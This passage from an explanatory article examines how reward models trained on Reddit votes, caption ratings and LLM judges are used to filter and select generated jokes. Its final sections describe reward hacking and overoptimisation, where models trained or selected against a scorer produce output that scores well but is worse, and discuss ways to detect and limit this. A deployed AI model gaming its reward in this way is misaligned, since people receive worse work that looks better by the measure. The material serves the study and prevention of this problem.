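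On test pairs from 2013, the vote model picked the reply with more votes 68.3% of the time. Scoring replies by their length got 53.1%, and scoring them by the average popularity of their words got 57.1%, so the model had learned more than length and vocabulary. In one of the paper's examples, the model scored replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). It gave "Me too!" 0.17 and an offer of a free textbook 0.61. Removing the link from the offer lowered its score only slightly.

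The test on machine-written replies is more relevant to filtering. Gao and colleagues showed five judges each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply they would rather send or receive. A weighted combination of the three feedback models, for votes, replies and conversation length, matched the judges' choices 62.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.2% when they multiplied that combination by a score for how human-like the reply was.

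The gain is large because the feedback models were trained only on comparisons between comments that people wrote for the same thread, nearly all of them coherent and on topic. They had little opportunity to learn that an irrelevant reply is bad. When Gao and colleagues gave the vote model a real reply and a random comment from elsewhere on Reddit, it scored the real one higher only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. The human-likeness model, which was trained on such mismatched replies, did so 86.4% of the time.

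A scorer trained on r/Jokes probably has the same blind spot. People post jokes that make some sense, so few of the votes are on jokes with no point or with a punchline that belongs to a different setup. Language models sometimes write jokes like these, so anyone who filters generated jokes with such a scorer should add a separate check for coherence or include failed machine-written jokes in the training data.

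Newer models do better on this kind of data. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) applied the DialogRPT approach to a small Llama 3 model and comments from 45 Reddit forums. Accuracy averaged 80.9% but was only 68.0% in r/ProgrammerHumor. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that was simply asked to choose, got 57.9%.

The scorer that reached 80.9% was trained on comments from 2022, and it scored only 56.2% on comments from January 2023. A version that also received information about timing scored 83.7% on the 2022 comments and 68.0% on the later ones. Readers' taste is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the scorer had probably learned something particular to the 2022 data, such as that year's topics or patterns in when people commented. Testing a vote-trained scorer only on texts from its own training period may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will do on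 new ones.

### Pairs in which the later comment won

The Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP) uses timing in a cleverer way. If an early comment beats a later one, the reason could be quality or the head start. If the later comment wins, it did so despite its disadvantage, and readers probably did prefer it. Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford therefore kept only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. (One condition listed on the data page gives the order the other way round. The page's explanation contradicts it, and so does the definition of the time field, which counts how many seconds after the losing comment the winner appeared and is never negative.)

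They collected 385,563 pairs from 18 forums where people ask for help or information, including cooking, engineering and legal advice. Each post needed a score of at least 10, and each comment a score of at least 2, meaning that at least one reader had upvoted the comment. They left out edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question. They took at most 50 comments per post, since popular threads would otherwise have supplied most of the pairs.

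The time rule removes the advantage of being early, but other distortions remain. A later comment can still get a lucky first vote and then benefit from herding. The selection is also biased, because an excellent answer that arrived first and stayed on top can never appear as a winner.

Stanford trained two models, called SteamSHP, on this data and Anthropic's data on which chatbot answers people preferred. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), picks the preferred answer 72.8% of the time. The smaller one, confusingly named *SteamSHP-Large*, has about a quarter as many parameters and reaches 72.0%. Its model page lists accuracies by forum, from 67% for baking to 82% for social science. These figures don't show that the SHP method is better than DialogRPT's, which reached 68.3%, because the pairs differ in topic and difficulty.

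SteamSHP reads the question and both answers together and outputs the letter A or B, rather than giving each text a Bradley–Terry score. To score a single answer, a user puts it in position A, puts a full stop in position B, and takes the probability of the letter A as the score. Almost any answer beats a full stop, so the scores crowd into the range from 0.8 to 1, but their order is still informative. Comparing two answers by their separate scores lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

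Stanford advises training on fewer but clearer pairs. It trained the smaller SteamSHP model only on SHP pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from any one post. These filters and a limit on length cut the training data from 392,000 examples to 125,000, and Stanford found that accuracy improved. The limit per post matters because the same comment appears in many pairs, and a model can start to memorise it. Stanford also advises testing a scorer on the kind of forum it was trained on, because a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars.

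*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study from Alibaba's Qwen team, partly contradicts this. The team paired answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, grouped the pairs by the size of the vote gap, trained a model on each group, and tested the models on collections of chatbot answers. Pairs with a gap of one or two votes were about as useful as pairs with a gap of 11 or more. The model trained on small gaps did worse on one test (79.9% against 85.2%) and better on another (75.2% against 71.1%), and the difference was small on the others.

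The two findings may be compatible, because Stanford measured the ratio between scores while Wang and colleagues measured the difference. A pair of answers with 2 votes and 1 vote has the smallest possible gap, yet it passes Stanford's test of double the score. StackExchange also has stricter moderation than most of Reddit, so a small lead there may be better evidence of quality. For a new collection of jokes, it makes sense to train with and without the close pairs and compare the results on fresh human judgements.

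Wang and colleagues also found that preferences carried over well between topics. A model trained only on the mathematics board did about as well on general chatbot answers as one trained on all of StackExchange. With 800,000 pairs from each site, however, models trained on StackExchange agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit.

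Wang and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, and the larger models also got better at recognising correct answers. Neither more data nor larger models clearly improved results on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues think one reason is that some of those tests favour long or elaborate answers, a bias that their models gradually lost. None of the tests involved jokes, but the result gives reason to doubt that more votes alone would produce a much better judge of humour.

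### What each label throws away

The two beekeeper jokes from the previous section show the differences. The unemployment joke, from 8 a.m., has a score of 401. The funeral joke, from 4 p.m., was better liked but has a score of 25.

| Label rule | What the model learns from the two jokes | What the rule throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the score | Unemployment 6.0, funeral 3.2 | Very little, so differences in exposure stay in the label |
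| Cutoff at 200 votes | Unemployment good, funeral bad | All differences between scores on the same side of 200 |
| Same hour, minimum gap | Nothing, because the rule forms no pair | Texts posted far apart, close results and the size of the win |
| Later text scored higher | Nothing, because the rule forms no pair | Every win by an earlier text, and the size of the win |

The first two rules teach the model that the worse joke is better. Both pair rules correctly skip the comparison, but this leaves less training data. r/Jokes is large enough that plenty remains. Its 122,309 jokes from 2019 average about 14 an hour, which gives roughly 1.7 million pairs of jokes posted within an hour of each other, before any minimum gap is applied.

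Stanford's time rule suits jokes less well. It works for comments because they compete within one thread, where the earlier one has had a head start with the same readers. Jokes on r/Jokes are separate posts, and one posted at a busy hour may reach more people than one posted earlier in the night, so a higher score for the later joke is weaker evidence that it is funnier. Pairing jokes from the same hour is probably better, though luck in the first few votes would still affect their scores.

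Pair labels also ignore how decisive a win was. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give the example of an SHP thread about cutting the sugar in recipes, where four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. An ordinary pair label treats 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9. Requiring a minimum gap would drop the close pair. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), for example, required the better answer to have 30% more upvotes. Cho and colleagues instead keep both pairs and replace the label with a probability based on the votes, which is 0.52 for the close pair and 0.91 for the clear one.

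A less detailed label can work better, particularly when the scorer will later serve a different audience. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested this with pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. One version of a model learned from the pairs unchanged, while the other learned only to call the winner of each pair good and the loser bad. Both versions were then trained a little further on a new task, such as judging summaries. The good-or-bad version did better on average, by about 5 percentage points after 500 new pairs and 2 points after 5,000.

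The paper's explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns one crowd's detailed preferences and has to unlearn some of them when the next crowd ranks things differently. Someone with half a million r/Jokes scores and a few hundred judgements from their own audience might therefore do well to start with the coarse labels. The experiment did not include humour, so both coarse labels and rankings would be worth trying.

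## How is a scorer used to pick the best of many outputs?

A scorer can be used to pick from a batch of generated jokes through a threshold filter or best-of-*n* selection. How well either method works depends on the scorer's accuracy, how many good jokes the generator produces, and how much its jokes differ from one another.

### Filtering with a threshold

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 jokes and 50 of them are good. A classifier passes 70% of the good jokes and 20% of the bad ones. That lets through 35 good jokes and 190 bad ones, so only about 16% of what passes is good. The share is this low, even though the classifier is right about 80% of the time, because there are 19 bad jokes for every good one.

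Such a filter is useful if a person reads what passes. To find ten good jokes, an editor would have to read about 200 unfiltered jokes but only 64 filtered ones. The generator has to write about 290 jokes instead of 200 to supply those 64, because the filter also rejects some good ones, but generating the extra jokes takes little compute.

The table shows the effect of raising the threshold for the same 1,000 jokes, assuming that the scores of good and bad jokes each follow a normal distribution of the same width.

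| Threshold | Good jokes kept (of 50) | Bad jokes kept (of 950) | Share of kept jokes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Moderate | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| Strict | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Very strict | 5 | 4 | 56% |

A website that publishes jokes without review would want the strictest of these, and even then nearly half of its jokes would be bad. An editor who wants a shortlist could use the moderate one.

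The share of good jokes in the filtered set depends on the generator as well as the filter. If 20% of the generator's jokes were good, the moderate threshold would produce a set that was 47% good. If only 1% were good, the set would be 3% good. Anyone choosing a threshold should label a sample of jokes from the generator they plan to use, because a threshold that worked on r/Jokes posts may work badly on a model's output.

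Running the same filter twice changes nothing, because it gives each joke the same score both times. A second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, as DialogRPT's human-likeness score did.

### Best-of-n selection

To choose one lighthouse joke out of 50, a program usually works in this order:

1. The generator writes 50 candidates.
2. Simple checks remove any that break a fixed rule, such as a length limit or a required word.
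3. Another check removes near-copies.
4. The scorer gives each remaining joke a number.
5. The program keeps the joke with the highest number, or returns nothing if even that one falls below a minimum.

If each of the 50 candidates independently has a 5% chance of being good, there is a 92% chance that at least one is good, so the difficulty is finding it.

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much selection can help. Let quality mean the average opinion of the intended audience, and suppose that quality and score both follow normal distributions and have a linear relationship. Then

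expected gain = *ρ* × *m*

where *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality, and *m* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The gain is in standard deviations of quality among the candidates. The formula works because a joke's quality splits into a part that the score predicts, which is *ρ* times the score, and a remainder unrelated to the score. Picking the highest of *n* scores raises the predicted part to *ρ* × *m* on average, and the remainder still averages zero.

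The value of *m* grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 50 candidates to 100 increases the gain by only about 11%.

Most papers report pairwise accuracy instead of correlation. Under the same assumptions, the two are related by

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*) ÷ π

The scorer ranks a pair correctly when it gives the better joke the higher score, and this formula gives the probability of that for two randomly chosen jokes. Solving for *ρ* gives *ρ* = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). The last column below shows where a joke with the expected gain would rank in the pool.

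| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation | Expected gain with 50 candidates | Better than this share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 52% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.70 | 76% |
| 72% | 0.64 | 1.43 | 92% |
| 83% | 0.86 | 1.94 | 97% |
| 100% | 1 | 2.25 | 99% |

A scorer with 60% accuracy is useful when there are 50 candidates to choose from, even though 60% looks poor as a test result. Raising the accuracy to 72% would double the gain from selection, which no realistic number of extra candidates could do.

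These numbers are illustrative. Published accuracies rarely come from random pairs of candidates for the same prompt. If the test pairs had very different vote scores, the accuracy overstates how well the scorer can rank 50 jokes of similar quality. If each test label is one person's choice, the accuracy may understate how good the scorer is, because some of its apparent errors just reflect that person's taste. The formula also assumes that the scorer is as reliable for extreme scores as for ordinary ones. In practice, selecting for very high scores also picks jokes that the scorer overrates, which is how overoptimisation starts.

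The candidates also have to be independent. If the 50 jokes are variations on ten ideas, the search is closer to best-of-10, and the expected gain falls by about a third. People who build such systems therefore spend a lot of effort on variety.

### The SemEval-2026 system

Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry used this approach. Its 50 candidates per prompt came from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which expanded and refined lists of associations before combining them into jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov also used a sampling method that favours answers a model would rarely give. Programs then removed jokes that were too long or lacked a required word, grouped near-duplicates by meaning, and kept the most central joke from each group.

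Tikhonov and Ivanov's scorer is unusual because it judges jokes by a short list of readable features. To find the features, they showed a language model each pair of jokes in their training data and asked for 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the two differed. They grouped the several thousand descriptions by meaning, dropped the small groups and merged those that overlapped. This left 17 features, including a clear punchline, purposeful wordplay, economy of words, self-deprecation and dark humour.

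A language model then compares two jokes on each feature. In one of the paper's examples, the first joke is an exchange about how many digits of pi someone knows, and the second is a pun on "irrational". The first scores 1.0 for natural dialogue, meaning it fits that feature much better than the second, and 0.0 for wordplay. A regression trained on human choices drops the features that add little, weights the rest and predicts which joke people would prefer.

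Comparing every pair among 50 candidates would take 1,225 comparisons. Tikhonov and Ivanov began with random pairs and then added the most informative ones, such as those linking groups of jokes that had not yet been compared with each other. In theory, a number of comparisons proportional to *n* log *n* can be enough to rank *n* candidates, which is perhaps a few hundred for 50. A Bradley–Terry model, or a similar rating method, turned the predicted winners into one ranking, and the top joke became the entry.

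They also trained a simpler version that rates each joke separately on the 17 features and compares the totals. It was less accurate on all three datasets. On Reddit, for example, it reached 63%, compared with 83% for the pairwise version. A language model can probably detect subtle differences between two jokes more easily when it compares them side by side.

### Accuracy on other audiences

Tikhonov and Ivanov trained the pairwise scorer separately on three sets of human preferences and tested each version on all three. The first set came from Reddit votes. The second, Humor Mechanics, contains jokes by people and models, labelled by paid raters recruited through the data-labelling company Scale AI. The third came from visitors to Humor Arena, who compared generated one-liners.

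| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit version is the most accurate on its own audience and nearly useless on the other two. By the formula above, using it to choose among 50 jokes for Humor Arena visitors would gain about 0.07 standard deviations, hardly better than picking at random. It must have relied mostly on features that predict little besides votes on r/Jokes. Some of the failure may come from differences between the jokes, not just the audiences, since Reddit users voted on posts by other users and Humor Arena contains only generated jokes.

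The version trained on paid raters was more accurate on Reddit pairs (72%) than on new examples from its own dataset (64%). A scorer is unlikely to predict another audience's choices better than those of the audience it was trained on, so the Reddit pairs are probably easier, or the paid raters' choices are less consistent. It also reached 66% on Humor Arena. These results make it the best of the three for an unknown audience, even though the other two are more accurate on their own datasets.

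Tikhonov and Ivanov conclude that humour preferences are partly shared and partly specific to a community. Their regressions kept the features for a clear punchline and for subverting expectations on every dataset, while other features mattered only to some audiences. Accuracy on the original crowd is therefore a poor guide, so anyone choosing a scorer should test it on a few hundred judgements from the people who will read the jokes.

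They had hoped to do this themselves with feedback from the competition's trial phase, but the rules of the final phase did not allow it. Instead, they selected jokes with the Humor Arena version, the closest match they had to the competition's voters. They used the same 17 features for Chinese and Spanish.

### A shared first place

The competition, MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate), asked for jokes that were about recent headlines or contained an unusual pair of words, so that models couldn't just repeat memorised jokes. According to MWAHAHA Competition's *Results* page, the voters were volunteers from the open web and paid workers from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. The organisers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the voters' choices into ratings.

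Tikhonov and Ivanov's system also came second in Spanish, but its first places in English and Chinese were ties. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, the organisers' overview, that 37 teams submitted systems and that a baseline tied for first in every part of the competition. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, with simple prompts. Most of the elaborate systems that beat it did so only slightly, with overlapping confidence intervals.

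A system's rank depends on how many others are significantly better, so many systems can share a place. When one team asked about its position, Castro replied in the thread *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026) that it had tied for first with eight other systems, including the baseline. The winning pair had not beaten the baseline in the trial phase either. The organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) lists the pair's team at 1081 points in English and the baseline at 1096, again with overlapping intervals.

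The voting was too coarse to detect small improvements. Tikhonov and Ivanov's final English rating was 1041, with a 95% confidence interval from 1009 to 1064. On the usual Elo scale, a 30-point lead means winning about 54% of direct contests, so a system could be a little funnier than the baseline and still tie with it.

This result weakens the case that selection is the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that selection is useless, because the baseline and the winning entry used different generators. To isolate the scorer's effect, someone would have to show people its chosen jokes alongside random candidates from the same pool. Tikhonov and Ivanov have released their candidates and rankings, so this test is possible.

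*INF-rsrs*, another system that generated many jokes and then selected from them, also tied for first, as did a simply prompted model. Bazzo, Faé and colleagues (2026), in *INF-rsrs at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that there is a firm limit to how well simple prompting can do in creative work. They may be right, but because of the tie, this competition offers no evidence that selection can exceed that limit.

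### Cartoon captions with and without selection

Better evidence on selection comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. A typical cartoon receives about 6,000 captions. Since 2016, visitors to a website have rated them as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published 284 million of these ratings, covering more than 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

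Ratings gathered this way avoid one of the main problems with Reddit votes. The website decides which captions each visitor sees and records unfavourable ratings too, so a caption's average doesn't rise just because more people see it. To show promising captions more often, the site adds to each caption's average a bonus that shrinks as ratings accumulate, and shows the caption with the highest total. Captions in the top 5% get an average of 821 ratings and those in the bottom half about 85, which makes the top captions' averages more precise. Ratings are low overall, with an average of 1.21, and even the ten best captions in a contest average only 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny".

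Zhang and colleagues used this data to test best-of-*n* selection and several kinds of training on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They first trained a reward model on pairs of captions for the same cartoon, using only pairs in which the captions' average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart. The reward model chose the higher-rated caption 74% of the time on pairs from other contests.

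For each of 91 new cartoons, Mistral-7B wrote 50 captions and the reward model kept the ten it scored highest. Versions of GPT-4 compared each group of ten with ten human captions from the middle of the contest's ranking. One judge picked the funnier group overall, and another picked the group with the funniest single caption.

| How Mistral-7B's captions were produced | Wins for the whole group | Wins for the best caption |
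|---|---|---|
| Ten captions, no selection | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Best ten of 50 | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human captions | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward model | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31.3% | 30.2% |

Selection raised the overall win rate by ten percentage points, or about nine cartoons out of 91. It also helped against human captions with higher rankings. But it did not improve the best caption in each group, which is what matters to someone who wants a single joke. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model favoured a small set of good captions, none of them outstanding. The selected captions were also more alike in wording and meaning than the unselected ones.

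Another, simpler reason is probably the quality of the candidates. The 74% accuracy was measured on human captions with clearly different ratings, while the 50 candidates all came from one small model and may have differed much less. If none of them was excellent, even a perfect scorer couldn't have picked an excellent one.

Fine-tuning on human captions made the model worse. It learned to imitate captions from each contest's top 1,000, most of which are not very funny. The model trained with reinforcement learning did no better overall than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training led the generator to write unfamiliar captions that the reward model scored inaccurately, an example of overoptimisation.

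Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the preferred and rejected captions, without a separate reward model. It did far better than the other four methods on the best caption and produced the most varied captions. This makes it a serious alternative to filtering when developers can modify the generator, but it doesn't always have an advantage. In *HumorGen* (2026), a study that trained small joke-writing models, a version with DPO scored 1135 and one with only supervised fine-tuning scored 1140, a difference well within the margin of error. A language model judged the outputs in both studies.

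### Language models as judges of jokes

An LLM judge is a language model asked to pick the better of two jokes. Using one would be much easier than collecting votes and training a scorer. The judge that Tikhonov and Ivanov tried, without the list of features, agreed with people on 41% of Reddit pairs, 37% of Humor Arena pairs and 32% of the paid raters' pairs.

All three figures are strangely worse than guessing, and Tikhonov and Ivanov do not explain why. If the judge always named one of the two jokes, reversing its answers on the paid raters' pairs would give 68%, better than the trained scorer's 64%.

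The judge may have favored the jokes people liked less, perhaps because it rewarded polish or elaborate wording. Or the scoring may have been stricter than it seems. If the judge could call a pair a tie, and ties counted as errors, its accuracy could fall well below 50% even if it didn't favor the less popular jokes. The same could happen if it had to pick the same winner in both orders to get credit, since random guessing would then succeed only a quarter of the time. A habit of choosing the first joke can't explain the result by itself, because it leads to about 50% accuracy when pairs are randomly ordered.

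The second kind of explanation seems more likely, because other untrained judges have done better than chance. GPT-4o reached 57.9% on Reddit comments in the *PrefPalette* study. Zhang and colleagues asked several judges to tell captions from a contest's top ten apart from captions ranked around 1,000th, and got these results:

| Judge | Choosing between two captions | Choosing between two groups of ten |
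|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, shown the cartoon | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given a human-written description | 67% | 78% |
| A former *New Yorker* cartoon editor | not tested | 94% |

GPT-4 Turbo predicted the crowd's ranking better than individual members of the public did. This is plausible because each crowd worker reports a personal taste, while the ranking averages thousands of tastes. Comparing groups of captions helps the model because the oddities of single captions partly cancel out, but it didn't help the crowd workers, and it's unclear why. The editor did far better than both, which shows that the ranking is much more predictable than their results suggest.

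Unlike Tikhonov and Ivanov's judges, these were given five solved examples from other contests in each prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that in group comparisons GPT-4 models strongly favoured the option labelled A, sometimes choosing it again after the two groups had swapped places. They corrected this by requiring the model's preference for A to exceed a cutoff, which they set using a small sample of pairs with known answers. Anyone using an LLM judge to rank jokes should make a similar correction, or ask about every pair in both orders.

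An LLM judge that ranks human jokes well can still misjudge machine-written ones. GPT-4 Turbo rated ten captions by Claude 3 Opus funnier than a contest's ten best human captions 54% of the time. Six crowd workers preferred Claude's captions only 34% of the time, and the former editor preferred them 1.6% of the time. The editor found the human captions more concise and better phrased, and considered wordiness a serious fault in a caption. Zhang and colleagues had checked the judge only on human captions, which would not have revealed a general bias toward the style of language models.

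This matters for the many joke rankings that rely on LLM judges. In *HumorGen*, Llama 3.3-70B judged 5,250 comparisons between 15 models on 50 of the SemEval headlines. GPT-5 came first, winning 605 of its 699 comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the study came fourth, ahead of an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters. The confidence intervals are fairly narrow, but they measure only how consistently the judge chose, not whether people would agree.

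Picking the single best joke is harder than comparing two. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), models were given a description of a *New Yorker* cartoon and had to pick the funniest caption. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-4o did best with 23%. Models designed to reason at length did worse, with 20% for DeepSeek R1 and 16% for o3-mini, although o3-mini was far ahead on most of the test's logic and counting tasks. All of these models are nearly two years old. Low scores on this task also matter less for a filter, because it succeeds if it picks any good joke, not only the best one.

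Training on a few human judgements may fix much of this. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* that small-scale training on human preferences can bring language models to expert level at ranking humour. Tikhonov and Ivanov similarly found that a language model given 17 features and weights learned from human choices was far more accurate than one prompted for its own judgement. A sensible approach would be to train or correct an LLM judge with a few hundred judgements from the intended audience.

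### How generated jokes compare with human ones

In the SemEval competition, a cheap model with a simple prompt was hard to beat in early 2026. Castro and colleagues conclude that more work is needed to improve on simple use of the best models. All the entries came from programs, so the competition did not compare models with people.

Direct comparisons with human jokes give mixed results. *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) compared jokes from the Witscript generator with jokes by a professional comedy writer, measuring audience laughter instead of ratings. The generated jokes got as much laughter as the professional's. In the 2024 caption tests, human captions did better than the models', especially in the editor's opinion.

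The two studies set very different standards. Toplyn and Amir compared the program with one professional, while Zhang and colleagues compared Claude 3 Opus with the ten best of about 6,000 captions submitted by readers (the top 0.2%). The human captions had therefore been through best-of-*n* selection on a huge scale, with a real audience as the scorer, while Claude's had been through none. Winning a third of the time against captions selected this way is respectable, and GPT-4 Turbo chose Claude's captions over the median human ones 88% of the time, though it may have overrated Claude's here as well.

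Tikhonov and Ivanov note that this imbalance is common, because researchers often compare unfiltered model output with jokes that comedians or online voters have already selected. Models have improved a lot since Claude 3 Opus, so the 34% is probably too low for current ones. A generated joke today is plausibly as good as one by an ordinary contestant and often as good as a professional's. It is less clear whether models can match the best human jokes. A fair test would let them write thousands of candidates and have people choose the finalists.

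## What goes wrong when outputs are optimised against the scorer?

Every scorer overrates some jokes, so picking the highest-scoring joke out of 50 selects partly for quality and partly for how much the scorer overrates the joke. Overoptimisation means optimising for the score so strongly that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

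Suppose a joke's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the quality to expect from a joke with a particular score. (Leo Gao of OpenAI is not the Gao who worked on DialogRPT.)

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × *V*

Here *V* is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. It equals the square of the correlation between score and quality, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a *V* of 0.25. In that case, if the highest-scoring of 50 jokes scores 4 points above the average, about 1 point is quality and 3 are error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually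 overestimated what the item is worth.

On this account, the winning joke is worse than its score suggests, but adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the winner, because a higher score still means a better joke on average. A fall in quality must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues think the main one is that optimisation produces texts unlike any the scorer was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a scorer may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

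A feature can also mislead without being extreme. If informative answers tend to be long, a scorer may learn to reward length, and selection then favours longer answers that are no more informative.

### How far the output moves

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the selected or retrained output differs from what the generator produced at first. The unit is the nat. For best-of-*n* selection it depends only on *n*:

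KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

The formula follows from ranking every joke the generator might write by its score, on a scale *u* from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). An unselected joke is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of *n* jokes is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1) times as likely as an unselected joke to fall at point *u*. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-*n* jokes, which is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of ln *u*). For these jokes, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

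The result is 0.81 nats for 5 candidates, 2.93 for 50 and 5.91 for 1,000. Selection never moves the output very far from the original generator, because it can only return jokes that generator wrote.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each training step starts from the generator that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the divergence from the original generator grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing constrained it. A generator trained this way can write texts that the original would practically never have produced.

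Reinforcement learning needed more nats of divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, and also more to do the same damage. It optimises harder against the scorer only because it moves the model so much further from its starting point.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Asking people to judge the output at every stage of optimisation would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large reward model, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 against the small models and checked its answers with the gold model.

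The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* × ln *d*)

The constant *α* reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and *β* reflects how quickly the scorer's errors reduce that benefit. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger models were barely better than chance. The best-of-*n* formula, fitted to data on up to 1,000 candidates, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

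According to this formula, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since *d* grows very slowly with the number of candidates, overshooting the peak moderately does little harm. If quality peaked at 50 candidates, using 1,000 would lose about 18% of the gain, and using roughly 340,000 would lose all of it. Nobody has measured this curve for jokes, but it suggests that over-optimisation is a much smaller risk for someone who only filters than for someone who trains a generator.

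Gao and colleagues point out an important limitation of their experiment. Their gold model is right by definition, so they could study how a scorer differs from its labels, but not how those labels differ from what people really want.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them accurately.

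### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as *n* increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four possibilities. The theorem helps in choosing *n*, because a search for the best value cannot get stuck on a false peak.

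The HedgeTune algorithm finds the turning point from a sample of outputs that have both a score and a rating of true quality. It can also tune a softer form of selection, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. For jokes, the ratings have to come from people. A simple version would generate 1,000 candidates for each of several prompts, select the highest-scoring candidate from random subsets of 1, 10, 50 and 1,000, and ask readers to rate the selected jokes without knowing the subset sizes.

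The safe amount of optimisation also depends on how much data the scorer learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* passes about ln *M*, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. They trained scorers on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

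For best-of-*n*, the divergence is close to ln *n* − 1, so the number of candidates worth generating grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 22%, if all of them were relevant to the prompt. That may be optimistic for Reddit votes, because the theory assumes that labelling errors are random. More votes would not average out an error that they all share, such as the advantage of jokes posted at a quiet hour.

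*EvalStop* (2026) compares ways of detecting overoptimisation during reinforcement learning. A detector that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of those with reward hacking and also stopped 24.7% of healthy runs, because the loss levels off in both. A detector that used separate evaluation scores stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

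*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a rule for stopping best-of-*n* sampling early. A cautious version of the rule could still stop about 57% of the cases where more candidates might do harm, while the cases where stopping might be a mistake fell to 0.4%. A program can check the answers to these problems, but for jokes both methods would need regular human ratings.

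### Nonsense that scores well

Some extreme examples come from humour. In a master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry scorer on ratings from the *New Yorker* caption contest. It chose the better-rated of two captions about 65% of the time on unseen cartoons. Lange then trained a small Qwen model to write captions, with the reward coming from this scorer, a separate measure of surprise and relevance, or both.

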